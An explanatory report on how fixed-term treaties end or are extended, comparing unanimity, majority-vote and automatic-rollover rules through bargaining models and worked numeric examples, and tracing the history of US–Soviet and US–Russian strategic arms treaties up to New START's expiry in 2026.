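# Decision rules for extending fixed-term treaties: unanimity, majority vote and automatic rollover

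## How a fixed-term treaty ends or continues

A fixed-term treaty is an agreement between states that ends after a stated period unless the parties extend or renew it. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) cites a 2005 study by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in which two-thirds of a random sample of 146 treaties had a finite duration. The share was highest among economic agreements, at nearly 80 per cent, and lowest among human rights agreements, at 44 per cent.

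A treaty's extension rule is the clause that sets who decides whether the treaty continues past its term, and how. Treaties with identical obligations can have different extension rules. Suppose ten states have a treaty whose twenty-year term ends next December, and one government no longer wants it. If the treaty lapses unless all ten agree to extend it, that government can end it for everyone by declining to sign. If a majority decides, the government needs at least four others to vote its way. If the treaty rolls over automatically, the government has to send a notice before a deadline, and if the notice is late, it may be bound for another full term.

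### How a treaty stops binding a state

A fixed-term treaty ends most simply by expiring. The 1951 treaty that set up the European Coal and Steel Community had a fifty-year term, after which its provisions lapsed for every member at once. *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (Kouroutakis, 2022) gives this as an example of a true sunset clause. A stated term does not always end a treaty, however. The Montreux Convention of 1936, which governs passage through the Turkish straits, has a clause keeping it in force for twenty years, but it is still in force today. Kouroutakis calls such a provision a duration clause because it guarantees a minimum period and does not end the treaty automatically afterwards.

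Non-renewal is a refusal to continue a treaty for another term. A state that declines to renew has kept its promise for the full term, so it does not need a right to leave early. In a withdrawal, one party ends its own membership under the treaty's terms, often partway through a term, while the treaty may continue without it. Lawyers also call this denunciation, and Helfer treats the two words as synonyms. Most withdrawal clauses require advance notice, usually of six or twelve months, but no reasons. Arms control treaties are the main exception, since they often require the departing state to give reasons, although they generally let that state judge whether its reasons are sufficient.

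A withdrawing state remains fully bound until its notice takes effect, and it stays answerable afterwards for any breach it committed during the notice period. Some treaties, especially investment treaties, have a survival clause that keeps certain obligations in force for years after the treaty ends. Governments seldom withdraw. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but these involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements in his data, or 3.5 per cent.

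The parties can also agree at any time to end a treaty or suspend it. A suspended treaty continues to exist, but the states concerned need not perform it during the suspension and must not obstruct its resumption.

Separately, a state may gain the right to stop performing a treaty because another state has breached it. A material breach means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one side of a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. If the treaty has more than two parties, the remaining states must agree unanimously to terminate it, whether for the offender alone or for everyone. A single innocent party can still suspend the treaty for itself if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the parties. The usual example is a treaty limiting weapons.

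### The Vienna Convention's rules

These rules on suspension and breach come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 and which entered into force in 1980. Negotiators can write nearly any ending they like into a treaty, and much of the Convention applies only where they leave gaps. The United States signed the Convention but has never ratified it, so for that country it matters whether the rules are also customary law, which is binding without ratification. Helfer regards that as an open question for the default rules on exit.

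The basic rule, in Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that a treaty may end, or a party may leave it, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), from which the Convention grew, were prepared by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. They explain that everyone must consent because termination takes away all the rights of all the parties, whereas an amendment changes only some rights. A majority therefore has no general power to end a treaty early. It also has no general power to prolong one, and can extend a treaty over a minority's objection only if every party accepted a clause allowing this when it joined.

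Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on termination or withdrawal. A party may not leave such a treaty on its own unless it establishes that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice.

The drafters disagreed about the second of these exceptions. Helfer recounts that in 1963 Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared reports for the Commission, proposed sorting treaties by type. States could quit trade treaties and alliances, while treaties of peace and disarmament would continue indefinitely. The Commission preferred to look for the parties' actual intention and to treat the type of treaty as one piece of evidence among several. The final text restored the reference to the nature of the treaty but left out Waldock's list, so a government can still argue that the nature of a disarmament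 treaty with no exit clause allows it to leave.

The 1958 Geneva Conventions on the Law of the Sea are an early example of the difficulty. The negotiating conference rejected a withdrawal clause for the conventions that codified existing law, by 32 votes to 12 with 23 abstentions. According to the International Law Commission, some delegates thought withdrawal was inconsistent with codification, and others believed customary law allowed it anyway. In 1971 Senegal announced that it was leaving two of the conventions, and Britain replied that no state could leave them unilaterally. North Korea met a similar objection in 1997 when it tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the Covenant did not permit withdrawal, and North Korea eventually resumed reporting under it.

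According to the Commission, Article 56 does not cover a treaty with a stated duration, because the duration is already a provision about how the treaty ends. A state that joins for ten years under a text with no withdrawal clause therefore has no ordinary way to leave early unless all the parties consent. Koremenos and Nau examined 142 agreements in 2010 and found an exit clause in 60 per cent of them, but more than half of the security agreements had none. If a security agreement without an exit clause has a fixed term, a state's only ordinary chance to leave without everyone's consent comes when the term ends, and the extension rule governs what happens then.

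Article 62 allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. The International Law Commission hedged this ground with five conditions:

- the change affects circumstances that existed when the states concluded the treaty;
- it is fundamental;
- the parties did not foresee it;
- the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed.

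A state cannot use the article to escape a boundary treaty, or to escape any treaty if the state's own breach caused the change. The Commission also thought that a change of government policy alone would not normally be enough to invoke the article.

The Commission expected the article to matter "seldom or never" for fixed-term treaties, because a party unhappy with such a treaty can wait for it to end or use the approaching end to press the others for a revision. It still did not exclude these treaties, since the twentieth century had shown how much could change in ten or twenty years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that parties to an AI treaty might satisfy Article 62 if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because the article covers only changes that the parties did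 not foresee, and negotiators would probably have this danger in mind from the start.

### What an extension rule has to settle

Every extension rule determines who decides, what happens if nobody decides, and whether the treaty still binds a party that voted no. Drafters tend to write most about who decides. But when a deadlocked conference, a late parliament or the fall of a government prevents a decision, the outcome depends on the default, which bargaining theorists call the reversion point. The default also determines whether supporters or opponents of extension must act to get the outcome they want.

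A unanimity rule lets any party veto an extension, so no state can be bound by one against its will. Under majority rule, a state that votes against the extension can be outvoted and remain bound by the same obligations.

| Rule | Who decides | If nobody acts | A party that wants out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-consent extension | All parties together | The treaty ends for everyone | Refuses, and is free when the term ends | New START, a US–Russian nuclear arms treaty: ten years, with an extension of up to five by agreement |
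| Majority extension | A stated majority of the parties | Depends on the text | Stays in if it loses, unless it has a separate right to withdraw | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: a decision after 25 years |
| Tacit renewal | Each party for itself, by notice before a deadline | The treaty runs for another fixed period | Gives notice in time, or waits for the next period to end | Many bilateral investment treaties |
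| Open-ended continuation | Each party for itself, by notice at any time after the first term | The treaty runs on with no new end date | Gives notice and waits for it to take effect | Montreux Convention: twenty years, then until two years after a notice |
| No expiry, with a right of review | No decision on extension is necessary | The treaty continues | Can ask for changes, but the request does not release it | Geneva Conventions on the Law of the Sea: any party may request revision after five years |

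Tacit renewal and open-ended continuation are both forms of automatic rollover, but they differ in when a state can leave. Under tacit renewal, a state that does not want to continue must say so within a limited notice window, or it is bound for another period. Under open-ended continuation, a state is committed for the first term and can withdraw at any time afterwards by giving notice. The International Law Commission observed that six-month notice periods were usually found in renewable treaties, where notice is given before or at the time of renewal, while treaties that continue indefinitely more often required twelve months.

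### Losing one member and losing the treaty

When one state leaves a two-state treaty, the treaty ends, because the other state has no one left to owe obligations to. A withdrawal clause therefore has the same practical effect as a termination clause.

When a treaty has three or more parties, one state can withdraw without ending the treaty. Withdrawal ends the obligations between the departing state and each of the others, but the remaining parties are still bound to one another. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty continues even if its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force.

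Negotiators can choose a different result. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women ends if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties. The trade agreement between the European Union, Colombia and Peru, which Kouroutakis discusses, ends for everyone if the EU leaves, but continues if one of the Andean countries leaves. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, notice from any one of them would terminate the treaty for all five. Lawyers sometimes infer the result from a state's importance. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force without certain named states, and the commentator Mark Villiger, whom Helfer cites, assumes that a treaty of this kind would end if one of those states later withdrew.

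When an extension requires every party's consent, any one party can end the treaty for all at the end of its term, as either party could in a two-party treaty. This has the same effect as the Washington clause, even if the treaty contains no such clause. If one of ten parties refuses the extension, all ten are released on the same day, including those that wanted to continue. Those states can make a new treaty among themselves, but they have to negotiate and ratify it. If a state instead withdraws from a ten-party treaty, the other nine remain bound, and any of them that wants to follow must give its own notice and explain its decision to the other eight.

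The extension rule matters for an agreement to limit AI development because one state may be in the lead when the agreement comes up for renewal. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and recommends a five-year agreement that the parties may agree to extend by two years if they have not settled the conditions for relaxing it. The leading state often has the most to gain from leaving, and under this rule it could end the restraint on every party by withholding its consent.

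## How the default outcome shifts bargaining power

A leading state that can block a treaty's extension may want money, market access or easier terms from the other parties in return for its consent, rather than an end to the treaty. How much it can ask for depends largely on the treaty's default outcome, or reversion point.

### Bargaining against a bad fallback

The best-known model of the reversion point, in Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), is about local budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and alone decides what goes on the ballot. Voters can accept or reject the proposal but cannot amend it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance, perhaps zero or last year's figure. Each voter therefore compares the proposal with this fallback, and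 the official can ask for the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

Suppose the middle voter wants a budget of 100, and all voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is 80, the official can get 120 approved. A fallback of 60 allows 140, and a fallback of zero allows 200. If the fallback is 100 or more, no budget above it can pass. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". They concluded that most voters might be better off if the official could levy some tax without asking them, because this would raise the fallback.

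Romer and Rosenthal also applied their model to sunset laws. A 1976 bill in the US Congress would have required new authority for federal programmes at least every five years, in the hope of eliminating the useless ones. They thought it might instead strengthen any agency whose programme legislators were unwilling to lose, because rejecting the agency's budget would leave them without the programme. The members of an expiring treaty are in much the same position if one state controls the terms on offer.

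Oregon's school budget votes later provided a test of the model. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's budget, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that, as the model predicts, this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. However, two of the three had devised the model, and school voters, unlike governments, cannot pay one another for votes or leave the district's tax system while still living there.

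### Unanimity protects the default

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He compares national governments, where the veto players are presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties. He argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

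Under a unanimity rule, any party can block the extension of a treaty that is due to expire. If the treaty continues by default, any party can instead block its termination or amendment. The more parties there are, or the further apart their interests, the more likely a treaty with an expiry date is to lapse, and the harder it is to end or amend a treaty without one.

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) asked why the European Community and West German federalism kept policies that disappointed nearly everyone. His main European case was the Common Agricultural Policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices and produced huge surpluses. Consumers paid for it through both higher food prices and taxes. Reform required all the member governments to agree, and the old policy continued unless they did, so a single government that preferred the old policy could preserve it.

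Scharpf credits the political economist Elinor Ostrom with pointing out that the effect of unanimity depends on what happens when agreement fails. When states first create a joint system, each remains free to act alone if they fail to agree. A state with nothing to gain will stay out unless the others offer it a side payment. Once the system is running and its members cannot leave, existing policy continues if they fail to agree, even when circumstances have changed and it no longer suits the members.

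His cases had no expiry date. If a treaty lapses unless all parties agree to extend it, they are back in their founding position each time the term ends, and a state with nothing to gain can again demand a side payment. Under the same unanimity rule that preserved the agricultural policy, one refusal would end the treaty.

### Five states and one renewal

Suppose five states have a treaty limiting some technology, and its term is about to end. Compared with having no treaty, continuation is worth −2 to the leading state, +3 to state B, +3 to state C, +2 to state D and +1 to state E, for a total of +7. Assume for now that everyone knows these figures, and that the treaty is worthless to the other four if it does not bind the leading state.

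Under mutual consent, the leading state refuses and the treaty lapses, although the five states as a group would be better off if it continued. The other four can prevent this by paying the leading state at least 2, and they would pay up to 9, their combined gain from the treaty. State B or state C could pay the minimum alone and still gain 1.

The model does not determine where between 2 and 9 the payment will fall. If the leading state and the other four split the joint gain of 7 equally, the payment is 5.5, and the leading state turns a loss of 2 into a gain of 3.5. If the leading state can make a final offer too close to the treaty's expiry for a counteroffer, it is in the position of the school superintendent and can ask for nearly 9.

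Under a binding majority vote, the treaty continues by four votes to one. The leading state loses 2, and the others keep their 9 without paying anything. To block the extension by buying votes, the leading state would need two of the four to change sides. The cheapest are E and D, which would want at least 1 and 2 respectively, for a total of 3, more than the 2 it would save. But if extension required four votes out of five, the leading state would need only E. It could pay E slightly more than 1 and still profit, unless the others outbid it, so a high voting threshold restores some of its veto power.

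### When the leading state can leave

All this assumes that the leading state obeys a vote it has lost. Suppose instead that it can withdraw, and let *w* be its total loss from doing so, including lost trade, retaliation and damage to its reputation. Staying is worth −2 to it and leaving is worth −*w*, so it stays without payment if *w* is 2 or more. If *w* is below 2, the smallest payment that keeps it in is 2 − *w*. For example, if *w* is 1.5, a payment of 0.5 is enough.

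If *w* is zero, the smallest payment is 2, the same as under mutual consent, so majority rule gains the other states nothing. They win the vote, but the leading state leaves, and the treaty is then worth nothing to them. Majority rule helps them only to the extent that leaving is difficult, so drafters who replace a veto with a vote without making exit harder may change very little.

The same limit applies when a treaty first takes effect. The Fiscal Compact of 2012, an agreement on budget discipline among 25 EU countries, could enter into force without every signatory's ratification. Successive versions required ratification by nine euro countries, then fifteen, and finally twelve (Kreilinger 2012). There were seventeen euro countries at the time (Tsebelis and Hahm 2014, *Suspending vetoes*), so no single one of them could stop the treaty. The threshold removed each government's power to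 block the others, but it could not bind a government that declined to ratify.

### Rollover with a right to terminate

Negotiators might try to protect the treaty by having it continue automatically, while letting any party end it for everyone by giving notice. In the example, the leading state gives notice, the treaty ends, and all five states get zero. The smallest payment that prevents this is again 2. Each party still has a veto, and the rollover changes only who must act, when, and how visibly.

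Under mutual consent, the supporters of the treaty have to act. Suppose all five parties to a treaty want to extend it, but each has a 5 per cent chance of missing the deadline because of an election, a crowded parliament or a dispute over wording. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one party misses the deadline and the treaty lapses by accident would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). Under rollover, the treaty stays in force if a government misses a deadline.

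The default also affects when states can apply pressure. If a treaty expires unless it is extended, a state whose consent is necessary gains leverage as the expiry date approaches, because the others have less time to find an alternative. If the treaty rolls over automatically unless a state gives notice at least a year before the term ends, a state that wants to threaten to give notice must do so before that deadline.

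A government can refuse an extension quietly by asking for more studies, letting the talks stall and blaming the other side when time runs out. To terminate a treaty, it has to send a notice in its own name. If the resulting criticism lowers the leading state's payoff from terminating by 0.5, the smallest payment that keeps it in the treaty falls from 2 to 1.5. This loss has the same effect as a small *w*, and may be close to zero for a government whose voters dislike the treaty.

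| Rule | Result without a payment | Smallest payment that keeps the leading state in |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent | The treaty lapses | 2 |
| Majority vote, no right to leave | The treaty continues, 4 to 1 | 0 |
| Majority vote, free exit | The vote passes and the leading state leaves | 2 |
| Majority vote, exit costs 1.5 | The vote passes and the leading state leaves | 0.5 |
| Majority vote, exit costs 2 or more | The treaty continues with all five | 0 |
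| Rollover, any party may terminate at no cost | The leading state ends the treaty for all | 2 |

### When one exit unravels the treaty

A treaty often keeps some of its value without the leading state, because the remaining members can still benefit from limits on one another even if a stronger state is not bound. Bargaining power depends on how much each remaining member loses when the leading state leaves and with each departure after that.

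Suppose that the leading state's exit lowers the treaty's value to each of the others by 0.25. The values for B, C, D and E fall to 2.75, 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75, which are all still positive, so no other state leaves. If the exit instead lowers each value by 1.5, they become 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and E leaves as well. If E's exit then lowers the value to each remaining state by 0.25, B, C and D still gain from the treaty, and it continues with three members. If E's exit lowers it by 1, D's value falls to −0.5 and D leaves. D's exit reduces the values for B and C by another 1 each, which takes them below zero too, and the treaty ends.

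| Loss to each remaining state when the leading state leaves | Loss from each further exit | States that remain | Value left to the other four | Most they would pay to keep the leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | B, C, D, E | 8 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | B, C, D | 2.75 | 6.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | None | 0 | 9 |

The figures in the table are for a treaty that any state can leave without penalty. In the bottom row, where the treaty unravels completely, a right to withdraw gives a state as much bargaining power as a veto over extension. It gives much less in the top row, where the leading state wants at least 2 to stay and the others will offer no more than 1, so they let it leave and keep a treaty worth 8 to them.

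In that top-row case, the other four states would do much worse under mutual consent, because the leading state's refusal would end the treaty among them as well. If a replacement treaty cost them 3 to negotiate and ratify, they would be left with 5. They would rather pay the leading state up to 4 for its consent. A payment between 2 and 4 would leave them with between 5 and 7, compared with 8 under a majority vote with free exit. So the earlier result, that majority rule gains the others nothing when exit is free, holds only if the treaty cannot survive without the leading state.

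Exit costs also slow the unravelling. If every state loses 1 by leaving, the leading state still leaves, because it would lose 2 by staying. E would lose only 0.5 by staying, so it stays, and the unravelling stops after the first exit.

### Behaviour before the decision

We have so far assumed that the values are fixed when bargaining begins. But governments know the renewal date years ahead and can change their positions before then.

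*Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad 2010) models this for climate treaties. In each period, countries first invest in clean technology and then decide how much to emit. A treaty can fix their emissions but not their investments, which are difficult to verify. A country with good technology can cut emissions cheaply, so when the next treaty is negotiated, the others ask it to make most of the cuts. Countries foresee this and invest less as the current treaty nears its end, which economists call a hold-up problem. A Belfer Center policy brief gives an example of such bargaining from 2008, when governments seeking concessions on European emissions cuts complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

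The five-state example also has a hold-up problem. Suppose the leading state could spend 0.6 on adapting its industry, which would reduce its loss under the treaty from 2 to 1. The group as a whole would benefit from this investment. But if the parties split the gain from renewal equally, the leading state's share would rise only from 3.5 to 4, because the smaller loss also reduces the compensation it can claim. It would spend 0.6 to gain 0.5, so it would not invest. Under a binding rule that continued the treaty without payments, it would keep the whole benefit of 1 and would invest.

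Harstad concludes that negotiators do better if the default is an existing treaty than if it is no cooperation. In his model, the best arrangement is a long, ambitious treaty that the parties renegotiate over time. A country with poor technology finds such a treaty burdensome, which weakens its bargaining position, so countries invest in technology to avoid this. Harstad showed in *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* that short treaties can be worse than no cooperation.

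These results need some care when one state is far ahead. Harstad leaves out differences between countries, assumes they all take part, and sets aside compliance. A leading state that can walk away from the long treaty does not have to accept it as the default.

A party can also spend money to make failure worse for the others. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, consider two regions that set their own policies now and negotiate later. They identify three reasons for lax policy in the meantime:

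- **Brinkmanship:** a region that builds coal plants today will pollute more if the talks fail, which worsens the other region's fallback and weakens its bargaining position.
- **Effort substitution:** pollution will be higher if the talks fail, so a region that prepares for failure has less reason to invest in cutting it.
- **Raising the rival's cost:** if each extra tonne does more damage than the last, one region's commitment to pollute more pushes the other to cut further.

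Beccherle and Tirole show that pollution after the eventual agreement is higher than if the regions had agreed at the start, and in some cases higher than if they had never negotiated.

In the five-state case, the leading state can gain from brinkmanship even if the treaty is renewed. Suppose it spends 1 on preparations that would lower each other state's payoff from a lapse by 1. Renewal is then worth 13 to the other four states instead of 9. With an equal split, their payment to the leading state rises from 5.5 to 7.5, so it gains 2 for an outlay of 1. The group as a whole loses the 1 spent on preparations. Under majority rule with a right to leave, the leading state has a similar reason to reduce its cost of leaving, *w*, in advance, for example by finding new suppliers, because each unit reduction in *w* raises the smallest payment it will accept by one unit.

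The regions in the climate model have no binding agreement before they negotiate, while the parties to an expiring treaty are still bound by its limits, so they can prepare only in ways the treaty allows or its monitoring cannot detect. For an AI treaty, that might mean stockpiling chips. How much brinkmanship an expiry date causes therefore depends on how much preparation the treaty covers.

### Uncertainty, reputation and bluffing

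If the five states know one another's values and can easily pay one another, they always reach a deal, and the extension rule determines only who pays. Real governments do not know one another's values, and a leading state has good reason to exaggerate its losses. Suppose the others think its loss from renewal is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and they can make only one offer. An offer of 6 always succeeds and leaves them with 3. An offer of 2 succeeds half the time and leaves them with 7 when it does, for an average of 3.5. They therefore offer 2, and the treaty lapses half the time, even though renewal would still be worth 3 to the group when the leading state's loss is 6.

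An exit cost can prevent this failure. If the treaty continues by majority vote and leaving costs 2, the leading state needs a payment of either 0 or 4 to stay. If the others offer nothing, it stays half the time and they average 4.5. If they offer 4, it always stays and they are left with 5, so they offer 4 and the treaty survives. Under uncertainty, the default affects both whether the treaty survives and how the parties divide the gains.

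Some losses are also hard to compensate. Scharpf mentions losses of sovereignty, which have no obvious price, and losses whose size or timing nobody can predict. A government that believes a treaty is depriving it of a decisive military advantage may face both kinds of loss. The figure of −2 would then be misleading, because no payment the others could offer would be enough.

Romer and Rosenthal model a single vote, but a treaty may come up for renewal many times. The other states may refuse to pay 2 today, even though losing the treaty would cost them more, because they expect a larger demand next time. Scharpf found that in continuing systems nobody will settle for less than their benefits under current policy, and a payment for renewal could easily become one of those benefits. Reputation can also restrain the leading state. If it abandons one treaty, other governments may want stricter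 terms in the next, and *w* should include that expected loss.

Different parts of a government may also value a treaty differently. If an extension needs parliamentary approval, a divided parliament becomes another veto player and may let a treaty lapse that the executive wants to keep. Under rollover, the same division can protect the treaty if parliament must also approve a notice of withdrawal, but not if the head of government can send the notice alone.

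Beccherle and Tirole describe a case in which one region waits for the other's reluctant government to lose office because compensating it would cost too much. Waiting is easier if an existing treaty continues in the meantime. If the treaty is about to expire, its supporters may have to pay for a short extension before they know who will win the election.

The leading state may be bluffing. If renewal is really worth +1 to it, it loses 1 by letting the treaty lapse, and if the others know this, they can offer nothing and wait. Scharpf notes that Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant policy changes in the European Community by raising the possibility of exit. He adds that such a threat may have little credibility from a country that everyone knows has a great deal to lose.

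Bluffing carries little risk when renewal requires mutual consent. A state that gains from renewal can stall until the last week, then sign if nobody has offered it anything. Bluffing is riskier if the state has to give notice of withdrawal, because it must then either retract the notice in public or leave, losing its gain of 1 and incurring *w* as well.

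## Mutual-consent extension in US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms treaties

For more than half a century, the United States limited its long-range nuclear weapons mainly through fixed-term agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia. The limits in each agreement ended on a set date unless both governments agreed to continue or replace them, so a government that wanted to be free of them could wait for them to expire.

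| Agreement | Term | Extension clause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Five years | None | Lapsed in October 1977; both sides said they would keep to the limits |
| SALT II (1979) | To the end of 1985 | None | Never ratified; both sides said they would observe it, until the United States stopped in 1986 |
| START I (1991) | 15 years | Successive five-year periods, by agreement | Lapsed in December 2009 |
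| SORT (2002) | To the end of 2012 | By agreement, for any length of time | New START replaced it in February 2011 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years | By agreement, for no more than five years | Extended in 2021; lapsed in February 2026 |

### SALT I and SALT II

The SALT I Interim Agreement took effect on 3 October 1972 and froze the number of missile launchers on each side. It was to last five years unless the two governments replaced it earlier with "more complete measures", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. The agreement had no extension clause because the negotiators meant it as a stopgap while they worked on a fuller treaty.

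It also placed no restrictions on the most important American advantage, missiles with several independently aimed warheads. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, says that a delay in opening the talks gave the United States time to develop these missiles five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The United States could therefore keep its lead without leaving the agreement.

The Interim Agreement's five-year term ended before its replacement was ready. In late September 1977, the US government declared that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement if the Soviet Union showed similar restraint, and Moscow issued a parallel statement. Neither declaration extended the agreement, and either government could have withdrawn its own at any time. Unlike a statement of intent, a formal extension would probably have had to go through Congress. The arrangement lasted until the two sides signed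 SALT II in June 1979.

SALT II was due to run to the end of 1985 but never entered into force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted. Both governments said they would observe the treaty anyway. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it, promised as president not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This policy continued past the treaty's expiry date. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be guided by the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations, and that November it exceeded one of them by deploying another bomber armed with cruise missiles.

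### START I and SORT

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a much larger treaty, in July 1991. The break-up of the Soviet Union delayed its entry into force until December 1994, by which time Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined as parties. Article XVII of the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* set a much longer term of 15 years and required the parties to meet at least a year before it ended to consider an extension. They could extend the treaty for five years at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions. NTI's *START I* notes that each extension needed the agreement of all the parties.

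The treaty could therefore have lasted indefinitely, but the parties were required only to hold the meeting. The United States and Russia both preferred a new treaty with simpler and cheaper verification, but they had not finished it when START I expired on 5 December 2009. The day before, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev issued a joint statement promising to keep cooperating in the spirit of the old treaty. START I inspections still ended, and there was no legal basis for new ones until New START took effect 14 months later.

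SORT, also known as the Moscow Treaty, was in force throughout that gap but did little to fill it. Its text, which Outlook India published in full, is barely a page long. Each side had to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012, the same day the treaty was due to expire, so without an extension the limit would have applied for a day at most. The treaty had no inspections of its own, and either party could withdraw on three months' written notice without giving a reason.

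SORT terminated under Article XIV of New START when the new treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, so the two governments never had to decide whether to extend it. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) instead puts SORT's end in 2012.

### Article XIV of New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Under the second paragraph of Article XIV, the treaty was to remain in force for ten years unless a later agreement superseded it (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010). The same paragraph required the parties to "jointly consider the matter" if either raised the issue of extension. If they decided to extend the treaty, they could do so "for a period of no more than five years".

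Either government could therefore require the other to discuss an extension, but not to agree to it. The article set no deadline for the discussion, whereas START I had required a meeting a year before it expired. It also set no criteria for judging a request, and a government that refused did not have to explain why.

The other difference from START I explains why lawyers and officials on both sides treated a second extension as impossible. START I expressly allowed successive five-year extensions, while New START allowed only "a period" of up to five years. Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, calls this a one-time extension, as does the Russian state news agency TASS. The 2021 extension used all five years, so by 2026 it would not have helped to argue that the parties could divide them among several shorter extensions.

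A second extension of New START was not strictly impossible, because two states can always change their own treaty if both want to. Article XV allowed amendments, presumably including one to the treaty's term. But an amendment had to go through the same procedure as the original treaty, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The first extension needed no such vote because the Senate had already approved Article XIV, which provided for it, along with the rest of the treaty.

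### The 2021 extension

The Obama administration briefly considered seeking an extension of New START before it left office, according to the Congressional Research Service, but did not raise the matter with Russia. In return for its consent, Donald Trump's first administration pressed for China to join the talks, and later for a freeze on all American and Russian warheads, including the shorter-range ones that the treaty did not cover. In October 2020 Russia offered to extend the treaty for a year without conditions, and then offered a one-year freeze as well, but the two sides did not agree on how to verify the freeze. A news story archived on the website News Sniffer describes the American preconditions as unacceptable to Moscow.

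The United States relied on the approaching expiry date to win concessions, but the date fell after an American election, so Russia could wait for a new president. Joe Biden took office 16 days before the treaty was due to expire and proposed extending it for the full five years without conditions. The Russian parliament approved the extension within days. The two governments completed it on 3 February, two days before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

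Relations between the two countries were very bad at the time. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, had demanded the release of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny that same week, after a Russian court sentenced him to prison. Biden had also ordered an investigation into Russian election interference and a major computer intrusion. Governments can evidently agree to an extension without trust or goodwill, provided each prefers the treaty to no treaty.

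Extension can depend on timing, however. The ten-year term began when the two sides exchanged their instruments of ratification in February 2011. If they had done so three weeks earlier, the term would have ended under an administration that was still insisting on conditions for an extension. That administration might have compromised at the last moment, but without an agreement the treaty would have expired under Article XIV.

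### Suspension, a last offer and expiry

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. The Kremlin said it was not withdrawing and would respect the treaty's caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

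New START contained no right of suspension, and the US government called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Russia could have lawfully withdrawn by stating the extraordinary events that, in its view, jeopardised its supreme interests, but the treaty would then have ended for both countries after three months. By suspending instead, Russia avoided inspections and stopped exchanging data while the ceilings on American forces remained in place. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data.

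On 22 September 2025, with less than five months of the term left, Putin announced that Russia was ready to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired, if the United States acted "in a similar spirit". Russia would then decide whether to continue. He added that the arrangement would be unworkable if Washington upset the balance of deterrence, and mentioned American preparations to put missile interceptors in space. Liang points out that Putin did not make Russian restraint conditional on an agreement, or even on an American announcement.

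The White House press secretary said the proposal sounded "pretty good". On 5 October Trump, then in his second term, told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but no formal reply followed. In an interview published on 8 January 2026, he said of the treaty: "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement." In *Trump on New START*, Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, contrasts this with Trump's remark the previous July that removing nuclear restrictions was "a big problem for the world". Kimball adds that the administration had set out no strategy for negotiating a successor.

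New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump then effectively rejected Putin's offer, calling the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly" violating and saying that American experts should work on a modernised one. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that "even if we could have legally extended the treaty", an extension would not have benefited the United States. He objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

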